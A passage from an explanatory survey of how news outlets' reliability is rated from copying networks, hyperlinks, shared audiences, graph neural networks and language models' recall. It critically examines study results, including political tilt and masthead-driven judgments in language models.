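The classifier works poorly when few nearby outlets have labels. For example, it often misclassified Reuters and the Guardian. British news sites copy a lot from both, but none of those sites had a label, so when the researchers held out either outlet for testing, the classifier had few reliable neighbours to compare it with. Citation-based ratings have the same problem in any country or language where raters have labelled few outlets.

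Hanley, Okabe and Durumeric (2025), in *Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives*, looked for copying on a much larger scale. They collected 29 million articles published by 4,076 sites between January 2022 and July 2023, and used a language model to group passages about the same event into 146,000 stories. They then ran NETINF, an algorithm that uses publication times to infer where each site probably got a story. The table shows where each class of site got its stories. The classes come mainly from MBFC.

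| Site that took up the story | From reliable sites | From mixed sites | From unreliable sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 60% | 29% | 10% |
| Mixed | 43% | 44% | 13% |
| Unreliable | 32% | 41% | 27% |

Unreliable sites got almost three-quarters of their stories from reliable or mixed ones, so following the mainstream news shows little about a site's quality. Being followed by reliable sites is a better sign, because unreliable sites were about a quarter of the sample but supplied only 10% of the stories that reliable sites took up. Burdisso and colleagues found the same asymmetry with links.

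NETINF only infers copying, however. It assumes that each site got a story from exactly one other site, when both may have got it from a press release or a court hearing. The average delay between a site and its supposed source was 38 days, which is very long for copying news and suggests that many of these pairs reported independently on a continuing subject. The method also doesn't distinguish agreement from criticism. When Hanley and colleagues traced articles hostile to vaccines, the reliable site that appeared most influenced by the others was Science-Based Medicine, which quotes anti-vaccine claims to rebut them.

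Influence in this network again tracks popularity more closely than accuracy. A site's influence had a rank correlation of 0.57 with its popularity. The Daily Mail, which MBFC rates low for factual reporting, was among the most influential sites. It was also the most common source from which reliable sites picked up stories that had mainly circulated on unreliable ones.

The method was more successful at finding sites that work together. Hanley and colleagues ran NETINF on the roughly 40,000 stories that came mostly from unreliable and mixed sites, then divided the network into clusters. One cluster consisted of 338 sites that appeared to be local newspapers, with names like southindynews.com and northalaskanews.com. All of them belonged to one company, Metric Media, and largely repeated the same text. A reader of one site would have had trouble noticing this, because the repetition is visible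 only across the group.

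## Do links, audiences and text work better together?

In the 2018 workshop paper *Credibility assessment in the news: do we need to read?*, James Fairbanks and colleagues compared the links between sites with the text on their pages. Shukla, Panayotov and colleagues (2022), in *GREENER*, describe their link method as finding similar sites through mutual links and shared content. Most later systems use both links and text, and some add the overlap between outlets' audiences. To combine them, researchers usually use a graph neural network, a learned model that represents each outlet by its own features and those of the outlets it is connected to.

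### How a graph neural network works

Every outlet starts with a list of numbers, its features. These might be an embedding of its articles, its traffic rank or the number of sites that link to it. The program then runs a step called a layer, usually two to four times:

1. For each outlet, the program averages the current lists of the outlets connected to it.
2. It multiplies the outlet's own list by one set of weights and the neighbours' average by another, and adds the results.
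3. It replaces negative numbers with zero, which lets the model represent thresholds.

With a single feature, one layer looks like this:

new(X) = max(0, a × own(X) + b × average of X's neighbours)

Suppose the feature is the amount of loaded wording, from 0 to 1, and training has set a to 1 and b to 2. Outlet X scores 0.2, but its two neighbours score 0.9 and 0.7, an average of 0.8. Its new value is 1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.8 = 1.8. Outlet Y also scores 0.2, but its neighbours average 0.1, so its new value is 0.4. A classifier given only the outlets' own wording scores could not tell them apart.

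In the next layer, the neighbours' lists already contain information about their own neighbours, so X receives information from outlets two links away. A final step turns each list into a predicted rating. During training, the program compares its predictions with the reference ratings and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. Outlets without a reference rating are left out of this comparison but still pass on their features.

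The version above is a simple form of a design called GraphSAGE. A graph convolutional network (GCN) instead pools an outlet's own list with its neighbours' lists and applies the same weights to everything:

pooled(X) = Σ list(u) ÷ √(d(X) × d(u))

The sum covers X and its neighbours, and d is an outlet's number of connections plus one. A neighbour connected to thousands of sites therefore contributes little to any one of them. A graph attention network (GAT) learns how much weight to give each neighbour.

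The link formulas in the previous section spread a single number, trust or distrust, outward from rated outlets, and a researcher chooses how fast it fades. A graph neural network can pass along any feature, including those of unrated outlets, and it learns from examples how much the neighbours matter. But it has thousands of weights to set instead of one, so it needs many more rated outlets, and its ratings are much harder to explain. Unlike the link formulas, a standard network also doesn't use the neighbours' ratings as inputs.

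### Links to and from an outlet

Carragher, Williams and Carley (2024), in *Detection and Discovery of Misinformation Sources using Attributed Webgraphs*, tested graph neural networks on 3,211 news sites, most of them with MBFC ratings. They counted sites rated "mixed" or worse as unreliable, a little over a third of the total. Ahrefs, which sells search and link data, supplied 24 attributes for each site, such as how many university sites link to it. The researchers built one network from the ten sites that send each outlet the most links, another from the ten sites that each outlet links to most, and a third that merges the two.

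Their best graph neural network was 84% accurate, with an F1 of 0.82. Decision trees that used the same attributes without any network were 83.5% accurate, with an F1 of 0.76. The accuracies are nearly equal, so the case for the network depends on the difference in F1.

The F1 scores may not be comparable. Carragher and colleagues describe them as scores for the unreliable class alone. If that were so, an accuracy of 84% and an F1 of 0.82 would mean that the network found almost every unreliable site and wrongly flagged about a quarter of the reliable ones, but they mention no such lopsided result. The figures for politically extreme sites have a similar problem, since one network would have had to find more of these sites than its test set probably held. It seems likelier that the 0.82 is an average over both classes, and on that measure the decision trees would also score about 0.82. If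 so, the network added almost nothing to the attributes, though some of those attributes are themselves counts of links.

In most of the experiments, outbound links predicted reliability better than inbound links, the opposite of what Burdisso and colleagues found. Carragher and colleagues suggest two reasons. Outlets link to fewer sites than link to them, so ten outbound links capture more of an outlet's linking pattern than ten inbound ones. A site also chooses where it links, so its outbound links may reflect its intentions. Another possible reason is that a site's ten largest sources of inbound links are often junk. Unreliable sites got a larger share of their inbound links from blogspot.com, a free blogging service that people use to create fake links. Burdisso and colleagues counted only links from news articles, which are harder to fake. Outbound links are still easy for a site to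 fake.

The researchers kept only sites with more than 10,000 inbound links, mainly to exclude dead domains. This removed 87% of the domains that were up for sale, but also more than 500 working sites, so the results apply to established outlets. Established outlets can also change addresses. YourNewsWire, which many fact-checkers had identified as a source of misinformation, became newspunch.com in 2019, and a rating attached to the old name would not have covered the new one.

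Links were more clearly useful for finding sites that someone should check. Carragher and colleagues looked for sites that linked heavily to several known unreliable outlets, collected the other sites those linked to, and used classifiers to narrow the list. They rated a sample of 200 candidates by hand. About 42% were not news sites, but 83% of the news sites had mixed reliability or worse. Most of the news sites in the sample were on the extreme right and based in the United States, much like the unreliable sites the search started from. A search like this finds sites similar to those raters already know, so it could miss other kinds of unreliable site.

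### Shared audiences

Shukla and colleagues built their network from audiences, assuming that similar outlets attract similar readers. Alexa, a web-traffic company, had a tool that returned the four or five sites most similar to any given site. The researchers looked up every outlet in their data, then every site Alexa returned, and continued until the network had grown from about 1,000 sites to 78,000. The larger network raised macro-F1 from 45.2 to 60.6 with node2vec, the random-walk method that Gruppi and colleagues used on their copying network. Alexa's similarity measure also counted shared keywords, so the network partly reflects what the sites write about.

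The table compares macro-F1 on the two sets of outlets from Baly and colleagues' studies.

| Evidence | 2018 set (1,066 outlets) | 2020 set (864 outlets) |
|---|---|---|
| Text of articles | 58.0 | 61.5 |
| Best earlier combination | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| Audience network, node2vec | 60.6 | 59.7 |
| Audience network, GCN | 72.2 | 53.8 |
| Audience network, GraphSAGE | 86.0 | 56.2 |
| Audience networks with text and other sources | 87.2 | 69.6 |

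GraphSAGE scored 30 points higher for factuality on the 2018 set than on the 2020 set, although the 864 outlets come from the same collection. For political slant, it scored 52.2 on the 2018 set and 88.5 on the 2020 set. Shukla and colleagues attribute the uneven results to missing data. For example, Alexa had no time-on-site figures for more than 60% of the outlets. That is a poor explanation for a 30-point gap between two largely overlapping sets.

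Test labels may have leaked into the features. The researchers trained GraphSAGE on rated outlets to produce a description of each outlet, then cross-validated a separate classifier on these descriptions. If the two steps split the outlets differently, some outlets' ratings would have shaped the descriptions used to predict those same ratings. The researchers do not say whether the splits matched.

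The results on the 2020 set are more reliable. There, the three audience models together scored 63.5, about the same as the article text, and adding audience evidence to the other sources raised the best score by 2.4 points. This small gain suggests that readers' habits contain some information that articles and social media profiles do not.

Nobody can repeat the study exactly, because Alexa closed the service in May 2022. Other companies sell similar data, but their tools can only measure sites with enough visitors, so a new site may be missing from the network.

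Even a large audience network has gaps. One version with 67,351 sites breaks into 44 separate pieces, according to *A Multi-View Media Profiling Suite*, and a graph neural network cannot pass information from one piece to another. Under 1% of the sites have ratings. Manzoor, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *MGM*, get around both problems by letting an outlet borrow from similar outlets anywhere in the network, connected or not. Their program keeps descriptions of rated outlets in memory, finds the ones most like the outlet in question, and mixes their ratings into the prediction:

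prediction = η × network's estimate + (1 − η) × average rating of similar outlets

Suppose the network gives an outlet a 50% chance of high factuality, 30% of mixed and 20% of low. Of the five most similar rated outlets, one is high, one is mixed and three are low, which gives 20%, 20% and 60%. If η, the weight on the network's prediction, is 0.5, the blended chances are 35%, 25% and 40%, and the prediction changes from high to low. With η at 1, the method is an ordinary graph neural network. To save memory, the program stores only the small subset of rated outlets it is most likely to draw on.

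Manzoor and colleagues report that this improved ordinary graph neural networks by 10% on every measure. With article text added, the method reached a macro-F1 of 79.7 on the 2020 data, according to *A Multi-View Media Profiling Suite*. Like the link formulas, the method brings human ratings back into the calculation, so it depends heavily on having rated outlets of the right kind. The rating of a new type of unreliable site would still draw on whichever rated outlets the site most resembled, even if the resemblance was slight.

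### Five kinds of evidence compared

The same study, *A Multi-View Media Profiling Suite*, tests five sources of evidence separately and together: articles, Wikipedia descriptions, Alexa's audience network, a hyperlink network, and a network built by asking GPT-3.5, a language model, for five sites similar to each outlet. It uses the 475 outlets described earlier and a larger set of 2,550, of which 254 are for testing. The table shows macro-F1, with accuracy in brackets. The text rows give results for the best model the researchers trained on the ratings.

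| Evidence | 475 outlets, three classes | 2,550 outlets, five classes |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "high" | 24.8 (59.2%) | 13.8 (52.8%) |
| Articles | 51.5 (67.3%) | 41.1 (76.0%) |
| Wikipedia | 36.9 (57.1%) | 29.5 (63.7%) |
| Audience network | 42.1 (55.3%) | 30.8 (65.3%) |
| Hyperlink network | 37.7 (51.1%) | 23.3 (59.4%) |
| GPT-3.5 network | 27.6 (55.3%) | 28.0 (67.5%) |
| Best combination | 78.6 (84.4%) | 56.9 (74.4%) |

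Articles were the best single source on both sets. On the smaller set, all three networks were less accurate than always answering "high". Yet adding the hyperlink network to the articles appears to raise macro-F1 by a surprising 27 points.

Much of that gain may come from other changes. The articles-only row uses one language model that votes on each article, while the combination uses embeddings from a different model and a learned layer that merges them. The researchers did not publish a score for those embeddings and that layer without the links. The test set also seems to have shrunk from 49 outlets to 45, perhaps because four had no usable links. The articles-only model got 33 of 49 right, while the combination's accuracy of 84.4% fits 38 of 45.

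On the larger set, a learned layer that merged articles with Wikipedia, without any network, reached a macro-F1 of 51.8 and an accuracy of 75.6%. Adding the audience network changed these to 56.9 and 74.4%, while adding the hyperlink and GPT-3.5 networks instead gave 50.8 and 71.8%. So most of the improvement over articles alone came from combining the two kinds of text, and the networks made little difference.

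Even the five-point gain from the audience network may be noise, because macro-F1 is very unstable here. Only 30 of the 2,550 outlets are rated "very high", so the test set has about three. If a model went from finding none of these to finding one, with no false positives, that class's F1 would rise from 0 to 0.5 and macro-F1 by ten points.

The study's main results table also contains an error. For the larger set, the articles-only row gives a macro-F1 of 71.74 for factuality, far above every combination. All five figures in that row match a row in the political bias table, and the appendix gives 35.57 for the same model and 41.12 for the best articles-only model. The researchers cite the 71.74 when they conclude that text-only models are best at predicting factuality, so that conclusion is unreliable.

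The weak results for hyperlinks are not good evidence against links in general, because the network left out much of what makes links useful. The researchers stored every link in both directions, so a hoax site that links to Reuters looks the same as one that Reuters links to. Burdisso and colleagues got their best results by distinguishing between the two. The researchers also collected at most 50 articles per site, fewer than a large newspaper publishes in a day, and included links from front pages, where advertisements are common. Each site's only feature was a placeholder integer, so the graph neural network could use only the pattern of connections.

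### Links and text across the whole web

Kondrup and colleagues tested links on a far larger scale. Each of their monthly networks, built from Common Crawl's archive, has 45 to 51 million domains and at least a billion links. They removed domains with fewer than three connections, then trained models to predict PC1. The table shows the mean absolute error for December 2024.

| Evidence | Mean absolute error |
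|---|---|
| Always guessing the mean | 0.167 |
| Decision trees using simple link counts | 0.145 |
| Links alone | 0.128 |
| Text alone | 0.118 |
| Links and text, one month | 0.111 |
| Links and text, averaged over three months | 0.107 |

Links and text together beat either one alone, but not by much. Compared with guessing the mean, links reduced the error by 0.039 and text reduced it by 0.049. If they had carried separate information, the two together might have reduced it by nearly 0.09, but the actual reduction for one month was 0.056. Much of the information in an outlet's links is therefore also in its text. The researchers' main comparison, a fall in error from 0.162 to 0.107, makes the gain look larger because its baseline is a language model given only the site's name, which did worse than the decision trees.

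Links alone also produced the largest single error, 0.763 compared with 0.506 for text alone, perhaps because some sites have too few links to judge.

The link-only network represented each site with random numbers, so it could learn only from the pattern of links. Its error was lowest, at 0.129, when it gathered information from up to three links away, using 30 neighbours at each step. With only 30 immediate neighbours, the error was 0.138. Burdisso and colleagues, however, got their best results from settings that counted almost nothing beyond direct links, so it is unclear how many links out a system should go.

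Kondrup and colleagues also re-ran the graph neural network of Carragher and colleagues, using only the attributes they could calculate from their own data. Its error was 0.428, more than twice that of guessing the mean. An error that large probably means the model failed to train properly, so this is not a fair test of the original.

#### What the 85% measures

The study's other main result is 85% accuracy at separating credible domains from non-credible ones, using links and text from three months. The labels cover 662,575 domains, but about 98% of them come from collections of phishing and legitimate web addresses, and fewer than 1% come from lists of misinformation sites. The 85% therefore measures how well the system recognises phishing pages rather than how well it judges news.

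The labels for news sites barely affected the result. In a separate comparison, a model scored 76.4% when trained only on the phishing labels and 77.4% when trained on all the labels. Training on the misinformation labels alone gave the 47% mentioned earlier. The researchers did not publish the full system's accuracy on news sites alone, which would matter most here.

#### How quickly link evidence goes out of date

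To see how long a model stays useful, the researchers trained it on one month's data and tested it on the next month's.

| Evidence | October model, October test | October model, November test | November model, November test | November model, December test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links alone | 73.0% | 47.5% | 74.3% | 54.0% |
| Text alone | 71.9% | 73.3% | 73.5% | 71.6% |
| Links and text | 81.4% | 81.2% | 81.5% | 79.2% |

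After one month, the link-only model did no better than giving every site the same answer, which would have been right 58.9% of the time in November and 53.0% in December. The researchers attribute the drop to how fast the web changes, since only 19% of the links appeared in all three months. The model may also have learned to recognise particular sites by their random numbers, which would not have helped if the numbers changed each month. The researchers do not say whether they kept the same numbers.

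These figures again come mostly from phishing sites, which appear and vanish much faster than newspapers, so link evidence about news outlets may stay useful for longer. Even so, anyone who uses a link-only model should retest it regularly. The combined model lost at most about two points, which is a better reason to combine links with text than the small reduction in error on PC1.

### News links shared on Telegram

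The cleanest way to test what a network adds is to give two models the same features and let only one use the connections. *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection* does this for 6,106 news sites shared in 24,658 English-language Telegram chats. It connects two sites if they appear in the same chats more often than expected by chance, given the sites' popularity and the chats' activity. An outlet can't easily create these connections itself, because they depend on what many different people share.

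Connected sites tended to be of similar quality, but the correlation between their PC1 scores was only 0.22. Some of that correlation may reflect politics, since people share sites they agree with and PC1 gives higher scores to outlets near the political centre.

The researchers trained three kinds of graph neural network and an ordinary neural network that ignored the connections. All of them used features describing how links to a site spread, such as the number of chats and the size of bursts of sharing. Half of the experiments also included embeddings of the site's articles. The table shows three-class accuracy on the 1,222 test sites.

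| Model | With article text | Without article text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 55% | 47% |
| GCN | 57% | 50% |
| GAT | 57% | 50% |
| GraphSAGE | 63% | 53% |

GraphSAGE gained eight points from the connections when it had text and six when it didn't. With over a thousand test sites, an eight-point gap is too large to be luck, but it may be somewhat inflated. The researchers tried 81 combinations of settings for each model and describe only one split of the data, so they may have chosen the settings using the test sites.

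The GCN and GAT gained only two points with text, possibly because sites in this network have so many neighbours, about 153 on average. A GCN pools a site's own features with those of all its neighbours, so the site's own articles make up less than 1% of the mixture. GraphSAGE keeps the site's own features separate and can give them more weight.

When the researchers gave each site the average PC1 score of its neighbours, they classified 38% of sites correctly, barely better than random guessing and worse than always answering "questionable". The connections helped only once a model had learned how to weigh them against other features.

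Of the 171 unreliable sites in the test set, GraphSAGE identified 101 with article text and 42 without it. The ordinary neural network without text identified none, and a separate language-model classifier that used only article text identified 39. Even the best model, GraphSAGE with text, missed 70, about four in ten.

The test also leaves out the hardest cases, since every site in it had a PC1 score, which means at least one human rater knew it. Even among the training sites, 310 of 4,884 had no connection stronger than chance. The network can't help rate these sites, so their ratings have to come from their text or from how their links spread.

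## Can a language model rate an outlet from its name?

Language models' training text usually includes plenty about well-known outlets, such as encyclopedia entries, reviews and reporting by other newspapers. A model can therefore often describe an outlet from its web address alone. Rating outlets this way takes little work because it needs no articles, links or audience data.

A language model can rate an outlet by recalling what its training text contained about the outlet or by judging pages it is given. Recall reflects the outlet's reputation only up to the date when training ended, so it can't help with an outlet that launched later. Judging pages can help if they contain enough evidence. It is hard to tell which of the two a model is doing because most pages carry the outlet's name, which is why DCEF hides it.

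Recall also makes test scores hard to interpret. MBFC publishes its ratings on open web pages, which are probably in the training data of most large models. A model could therefore match MBFC's ratings by repeating them, which would not show that it can rate an outlet MBFC has never reviewed.

Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026), in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, found direct signs of this problem. They asked three open-weight models to rate 47 well-known American and German outlets and briefly explain each rating. About 1.8% of the explanations from GPT-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, mentioned MBFC or AllSides, a company that rates political slant. The share for Llama 3.3 was 0.04%, and Mixtral 8x7B never mentioned either.

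Whether a model named a rater was a poor predictor of how closely it agreed with that rater. On the American outlets, Mixtral's factuality ratings had the highest rank correlation with MBFC's (0.84, against 0.81 for Llama and 0.80 for GPT-oss). Mixtral may have learned the ratings without citing them, or learned the general reputations of these 27 famous outlets, which would produce much the same ranking. Outlets whose MBFC rating changed after a model's training ended would make a better test, because a model that had memorised the ratings would keep giving the old ones.

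### Scores for 7,523 sites

Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, tested recall on a much larger scale. The 2025 version of their paper covers nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1. Newer models have since replaced all nine. The researchers gave each model a site's web address and asked for a credibility score from 0 to 1, or −1 if it had no information about the site, then compared the scores with PC1, the composite of human ratings.

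Only 3,077 of the 7,523 sites (41%) got a score from all nine models. The models most often declined to rate little-known sites, and each company's larger models declined more often than its smaller ones. When the researchers checked 200 sites by hand, they found that smaller models more often rated a site they had not identified, or confused it with another organisation. Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, which belongs to the American Lyme Disease Foundation, for the site of the Animal Legal Defense Fund.

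On the 3,077 sites, the models' scores had an average rank correlation of 0.79 with one another but only 0.50 with PC1. Yang and Menczer suspect that the models summarise similar descriptions from overlapping training data, which would explain why models from rival companies agree so well. If so, a second model's agreement adds little evidence that a rating is correct.

A correlation of 0.50 is modest but within the range for human raters, whose pairwise rank correlations ran from 0.32 to 0.90 in the comparison by Lin and colleagues. It also slightly overstates the models' performance, because it excludes the sites they couldn't rate. The older GPT-3.5 reached 0.50 too, so two years of progress had made little difference to this task by 2024. Yang and Menczer warn that more capable models might not do better, though they couldn't test models as strong as today's.

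### Why another study found 85 to 97% agreement

Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, tested six models, also superseded now, and each correctly flagged between 85% and 97% of the outlets that NewsGuard rates unreliable. This seems to contradict the previous result, but the two studies gave their models different tasks.

| | Yang and Menczer | Loru and colleagues |
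|---|---|---|
| Outlets | 7,523 sites with a PC1 score | 2,286 national or international outlets from five English-speaking countries |
| What the model received | Web address | Text of the homepage |
| What it had to answer | A score, or −1 if it didn't know the site | "Reliable" or "unreliable" |
| Reference rating | PC1 | NewsGuard's two classes |
| Main result | Rank correlation of 0.50 | 85–97% of unreliable outlets flagged |

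The high figure covers only the unreliable outlets. GPT-4o mini, which both studies tested, also flagged 32% of the outlets that NewsGuard rates reliable, and Llama 4 Maverick flagged 35%. The test included 1,188 reliable and 1,098 unreliable outlets, so GPT-4o mini's overall accuracy must have been between 76% and 82%.

That accuracy can be converted into a rough rank correlation. Even a perfect yes-or-no verdict would reach only about 0.87 against a finely graded score, because it doesn't order the outlets within each class. GPT-4o mini's errors lower the figure to between 0.46 and 0.58 if they are spread evenly within each class, or less sharply if they cluster near the boundary. So the two studies may well have measured similar skill, even though their reported figures look very different.

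Outlets in the middle of the scale account for much of what remains. For 916 of the outlets, Loru and colleagues also had MBFC's credibility rating. The models were often more than 90% accurate on outlets with high or low credibility. Of the outlets with medium credibility, GPT-4o mini called 75% unreliable and Llama 4 Maverick 77%, while Gemini 1.5 Flash split them more evenly between reliable and unreliable. A two-class test requires one of those two labels for each outlet, whereas a rank correlation falls with every pair of outlets ranked in the wrong order.

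How well such a model works as a filter also depends on the share of outlets that are unreliable, which was nearly half in this test. If only 100 of 1,000 outlets were unreliable, GPT-4o mini, at the same error rates, would flag between 85 and 97 of them and 288 of the 900 reliable ones. About three out of four warnings would then be false.

Giving the models an outlet's homepage improved their ratings only a little. Gemini's F1 was 0.86 with the homepage and 0.78 with only the web address, and GPT-4o mini's was 0.79 and 0.77. The models could therefore achieve most of their performance from recall. Loru and colleagues conclude that models approximate expert judgment through learned associations and do not verify anything. The web-address result supports this for well-known outlets. Their other evidence, the keywords that models gave as reasons, is weaker because a model can give a plausible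 reason that had no part in its verdict.

They also compared a Gemini 2.0 Flash system with 50 Italian volunteers who followed the same procedure of choosing criteria, looking at the homepage and up to two articles, and giving a verdict. The Gemini system flagged every outlet that NewsGuard rates unreliable, but also 77% of the outlets the volunteers considered reliable. The 77% is weak evidence against the system, because the volunteers' verdicts showed no meaningful agreement with NewsGuard. The comparison covered only 27 outlets.

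### Asking eighteen questions instead of one

A single request for a label may use only a small part of what a model can recall about an outlet. *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* describes a way to use more of it. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 eighteen questions about each outlet. Seven were about its attitude to figures and groups such as Trump, Putin or Palestinians, five about its position on topics such as climate change or abortion, and six about the factuality of its reporting. They joined each outlet's answers into one text and trained a classifier to predict MBFC's labels from the words in it.

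The paper describes its method as imitating expert fact-checkers, but only its predictions of political slant do so. For those, the researchers also wrote prompts based on MBFC's definitions of left and right in 16 policy areas. The factuality predictions used only the 18 handwritten questions.

The researchers compared the method with two simpler ones. In the first, a model chose a label based on the outlet's name. In the second, it also received summaries of five articles, one at a time, and the majority label became the outlet's rating. Average recall, in the last column, is the mean of recall on high-, mixed- and low-factuality outlets.

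| Method | Accuracy | Mean absolute error | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "high" | 57.1% | 0.572 | 33.3% |
| GPT-3.5, name only | 51.0% | 0.619 | 53.5% |
| Llama 3 70B, name only | 56.5% | 0.471 | 60.6% |
| GPT-3.5, name and articles | 58.0% | 0.610 | 57.7% |
| Llama 3 70B, name and articles | 68.0% | 0.360 | 67.8% |
| 18 questions and a trained classifier | 80.6% | 0.206 | 74.4% |

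The accuracies in the article rows are not comparable with those in the other rows. The published scores imply that the article tests used 100 outlets divided almost evenly among the three classes, so giving every outlet the same rating would be right about a third of the time. Average recall doesn't depend on how common each class is. By that measure, the articles helped Llama 3 by about seven points, not the 12 that the paper reports.

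The 18 questions still did best, but the classifier that used them had also learned from thousands of MBFC labels how MBFC separates its ratings, while the name-only models had to guess what MBFC means by "mixed". A classifier trained on GPT-3.5's one-word labels, or on its answer to one open question, would show how much the other 17 questions add. The researchers ran such a test only for political slant, where the model's stated reasons were more useful than its labels alone.

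### Outlets the model has not heard of

The 18-question method made more mistakes on outlets outside the United States and, among outlets that still had an Alexa traffic rank, on the less popular ones. The researchers attribute this to the model having less training text about these outlets. GPT-3.5 usually answers questions about obscure sites anyway, and the classifier's input is then a guess.

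*Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* gives the clearest evidence on new outlets. It tested a modified version of the 18-question method on its own set of 300 outlets, and more than half of the errors fell on the 30 that had appeared after the models' release. The accuracy was 0.849, or about 45 errors, so the method would have misrated at least 23 of the 30 new outlets while rating over 90% of the others correctly. The paper's figures are inconsistent, so the exact numbers are doubtful, but the contrast is what one would expect if the models were recalling what they had learned about outlets in training.

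Kondrup and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini, a 2025 model that is the newest in any of these studies, though OpenAI has since replaced it too. Given only a site's name, it declined to rate 330 of 1,722 news sites (19%). With web search, it declined 98 (just under 6%). The paper also reports a refusal rate of about 40%, but that is for a second set of sites, mostly phishing pages, whose names a model is unlikely to recognise.

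Search made the model answer more often but hardly made it more accurate.

| Method | Mean absolute error on PC1 | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the mean | 0.167 | 0.546 |
| GPT-5-mini, name only | 0.162 | 0.765 |
| GPT-5-mini, name and web search | 0.158 | 0.719 |
| Classifier trained on page text | 0.118 | 0.506 |

By this measure GPT-5-mini was barely better than giving every outlet the same score, but the measure puts it at a disadvantage. The text classifier trained on PC1 scores and so learned how they are distributed, while GPT-5-mini had to guess what a score of 0.6 meant. A model that scored every outlet 0.16 too high would rank them in the right order and still have about the same error as GPT-5-mini. Kondrup and colleagues don't report a rank correlation, so their result doesn't show that GPT-5-mini was worse than the models Yang and Menczer tested.

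The small gain from search is harder to explain. A search for an outlet's name can turn up its Wikipedia page, its ownership and often its MBFC review, so the model could have looked up much of the answer. It may have searched badly, or found the right pages but rated the outlet on a different scale from PC1. A larger, newer model would probably search better, and a test of one should record which pages it used. If most of its accuracy came from MBFC reviews, it would be of little help with outlets that MBFC had not reviewed.

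### Political tilt

Of the nine models Yang and Menczer tested, all but GPT-4 and o1-mini scored left-leaning outlets higher, relative to their PC1 scores, than right-leaning ones. The researchers classified 2,683 outlets as left or right by whether Democrats or Republicans shared them more on Twitter, then subtracted each outlet's PC1 score from the model's score. They report the statistical significance of the gaps but not their size, and with so many outlets even a small gap would be significant.

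Assigning the models a political identity changed their tilt. When the researchers told them that they identified as Republicans, all nine favoured right-leaning outlets. As Democrats, all except o1-mini favoured left-leaning outlets. As Independents, five showed no significant tilt and four still favoured left-leaning outlets. The Independent role also brought the models' scores closer to PC1 than the default did.

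Wenzel Neves and colleagues suggest that the tilt may come from the experts rather than the models. On the American outlets, MBFC's factuality ratings had a rank correlation of 0.72 with Democrats' trust and −0.47 with Republicans' trust, though the second correlation was not statistically significant. A model that reproduced MBFC's ratings would therefore look left-leaning even if it had no political preference. Whether MBFC is right about those outlets is a separate question that depends on the human raters' slant.

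This explanation doesn't cover Yang and Menczer's result, because they had already subtracted the expert score. A difference in scale might explain it. Left-leaning outlets in their data tend to have higher expert ratings. Suppose experts give a typical left-leaning outlet 0.7 and a typical right-leaning one 0.5, and a model spreads its scores more widely, giving them 0.8 and 0.4. Both rank the outlets in the same order, but subtracting the expert scores makes the model appear to favour the left by 0.1 and penalise the right by 0.1. Wenzel Neves and colleagues found that their models' ratings were more spread out than MBFC's, though on a different set of outlets.

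Loru and colleagues made a better comparison by drawing equal samples of left, centre and right outlets that NewsGuard rates reliable. The models still wrongly flagged the right-leaning outlets as unreliable more often. The researchers think the most likely cause is that extreme rhetoric and false claims often occur together in the training text, so a model associates the vocabulary of ordinary conservative journalism with unreliability. Another possibility is that the reliable right-leaning outlets had lower NewsGuard scores and so were closer to the boundary. Matching outlets by score would show whether this explains the difference.

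### Does the name outweigh the story?

A model may use what it has learned about an outlet's reputation even when it isn't asked to rate the outlet. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave twelve models pairs of news stories with the same meaning but different outlets' names attached, and asked which had the higher journalistic standards. The larger models strongly preferred some outlets, whereas each outlet would have won about half the time if only the text had mattered. These models also had similar preferences to one another. The twelve were mostly small models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B.

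The next experiment used real news. For each of 3,855 events, a model chose among three articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Hiding or swapping the outlets' names changed the choices substantially, and articles from right-leaning outlets were chosen more often when they carried the name of a centrist or left-leaning one. Telling the model not to favour any outlet made little difference and sometimes strengthened the preference for the left and centre.

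These preferences probably depend more on how the training text described an outlet than on how often it mentioned the outlet. Khan and colleagues searched ten large collections of training text for outlets' names near the phrase "journalistic standards". The models ranked Fox News low and CNN and the BBC high, even though Fox News appeared near the phrase more often.

The effect extends to models that read images. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) made pictures of news pages that were identical except for the masthead, the newspaper's name at the top. They used eight outlets and six dull articles on subjects such as transport and public health, and asked whether the page came from a credible, trustworthy source. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open-weight model, the chance of a "yes", calculated from the relative strength of "yes" and "no" in its answer, was 99.8% under the New York Times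 masthead, 81% under the Daily Mail's, 34% under The Sun's and 1% under the National Enquirer's.

The model's ordering of the eight outlets had a rank correlation of 0.88 with MBFC's ratings, but with so few outlets the true figure could be anywhere from 0.26 to 1. The model clearly misplaced the Daily Mail, which MBFC rates low, by putting it above the Daily Mirror, which MBFC rates higher. Changing the masthead changed the model's answer about 1.8 times as much as changing the article from a well-sourced version to one full of warning signs.

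Liao and Cao overstate the case when they treat this as a failure to weigh the evidence on the page. They asked about the source, and the masthead is the most direct evidence of the source. A person asked the same question about a badly sourced New York Times article might also reasonably answer "yes". Khan and colleagues' experiment is better evidence of a failure, because they asked models to choose between stories.

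Relying on an outlet's masthead is safe only if the masthead is genuine. In Liao and Cao's tests, the logo without the name reproduced most of the effect, and a web address worked too. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name but only 53% under its X handle, @apfactcheck. The model was responding to a familiar string of characters without reliably connecting it to the organisation.

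## Why are sites that imitate credible news hard to catch?

Sites that imitate credible news are hard to catch because the people who run them copy whatever readers and programs use to recognise journalism. Some copy a particular newspaper, some invent a local one, and some fill a generic news site with machine-written articles. A model that rates a page by its masthead gives a page with a copied masthead the same rating as the original, and many readers judge it the same way.

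### Clones, invented newspapers and machine-written sites

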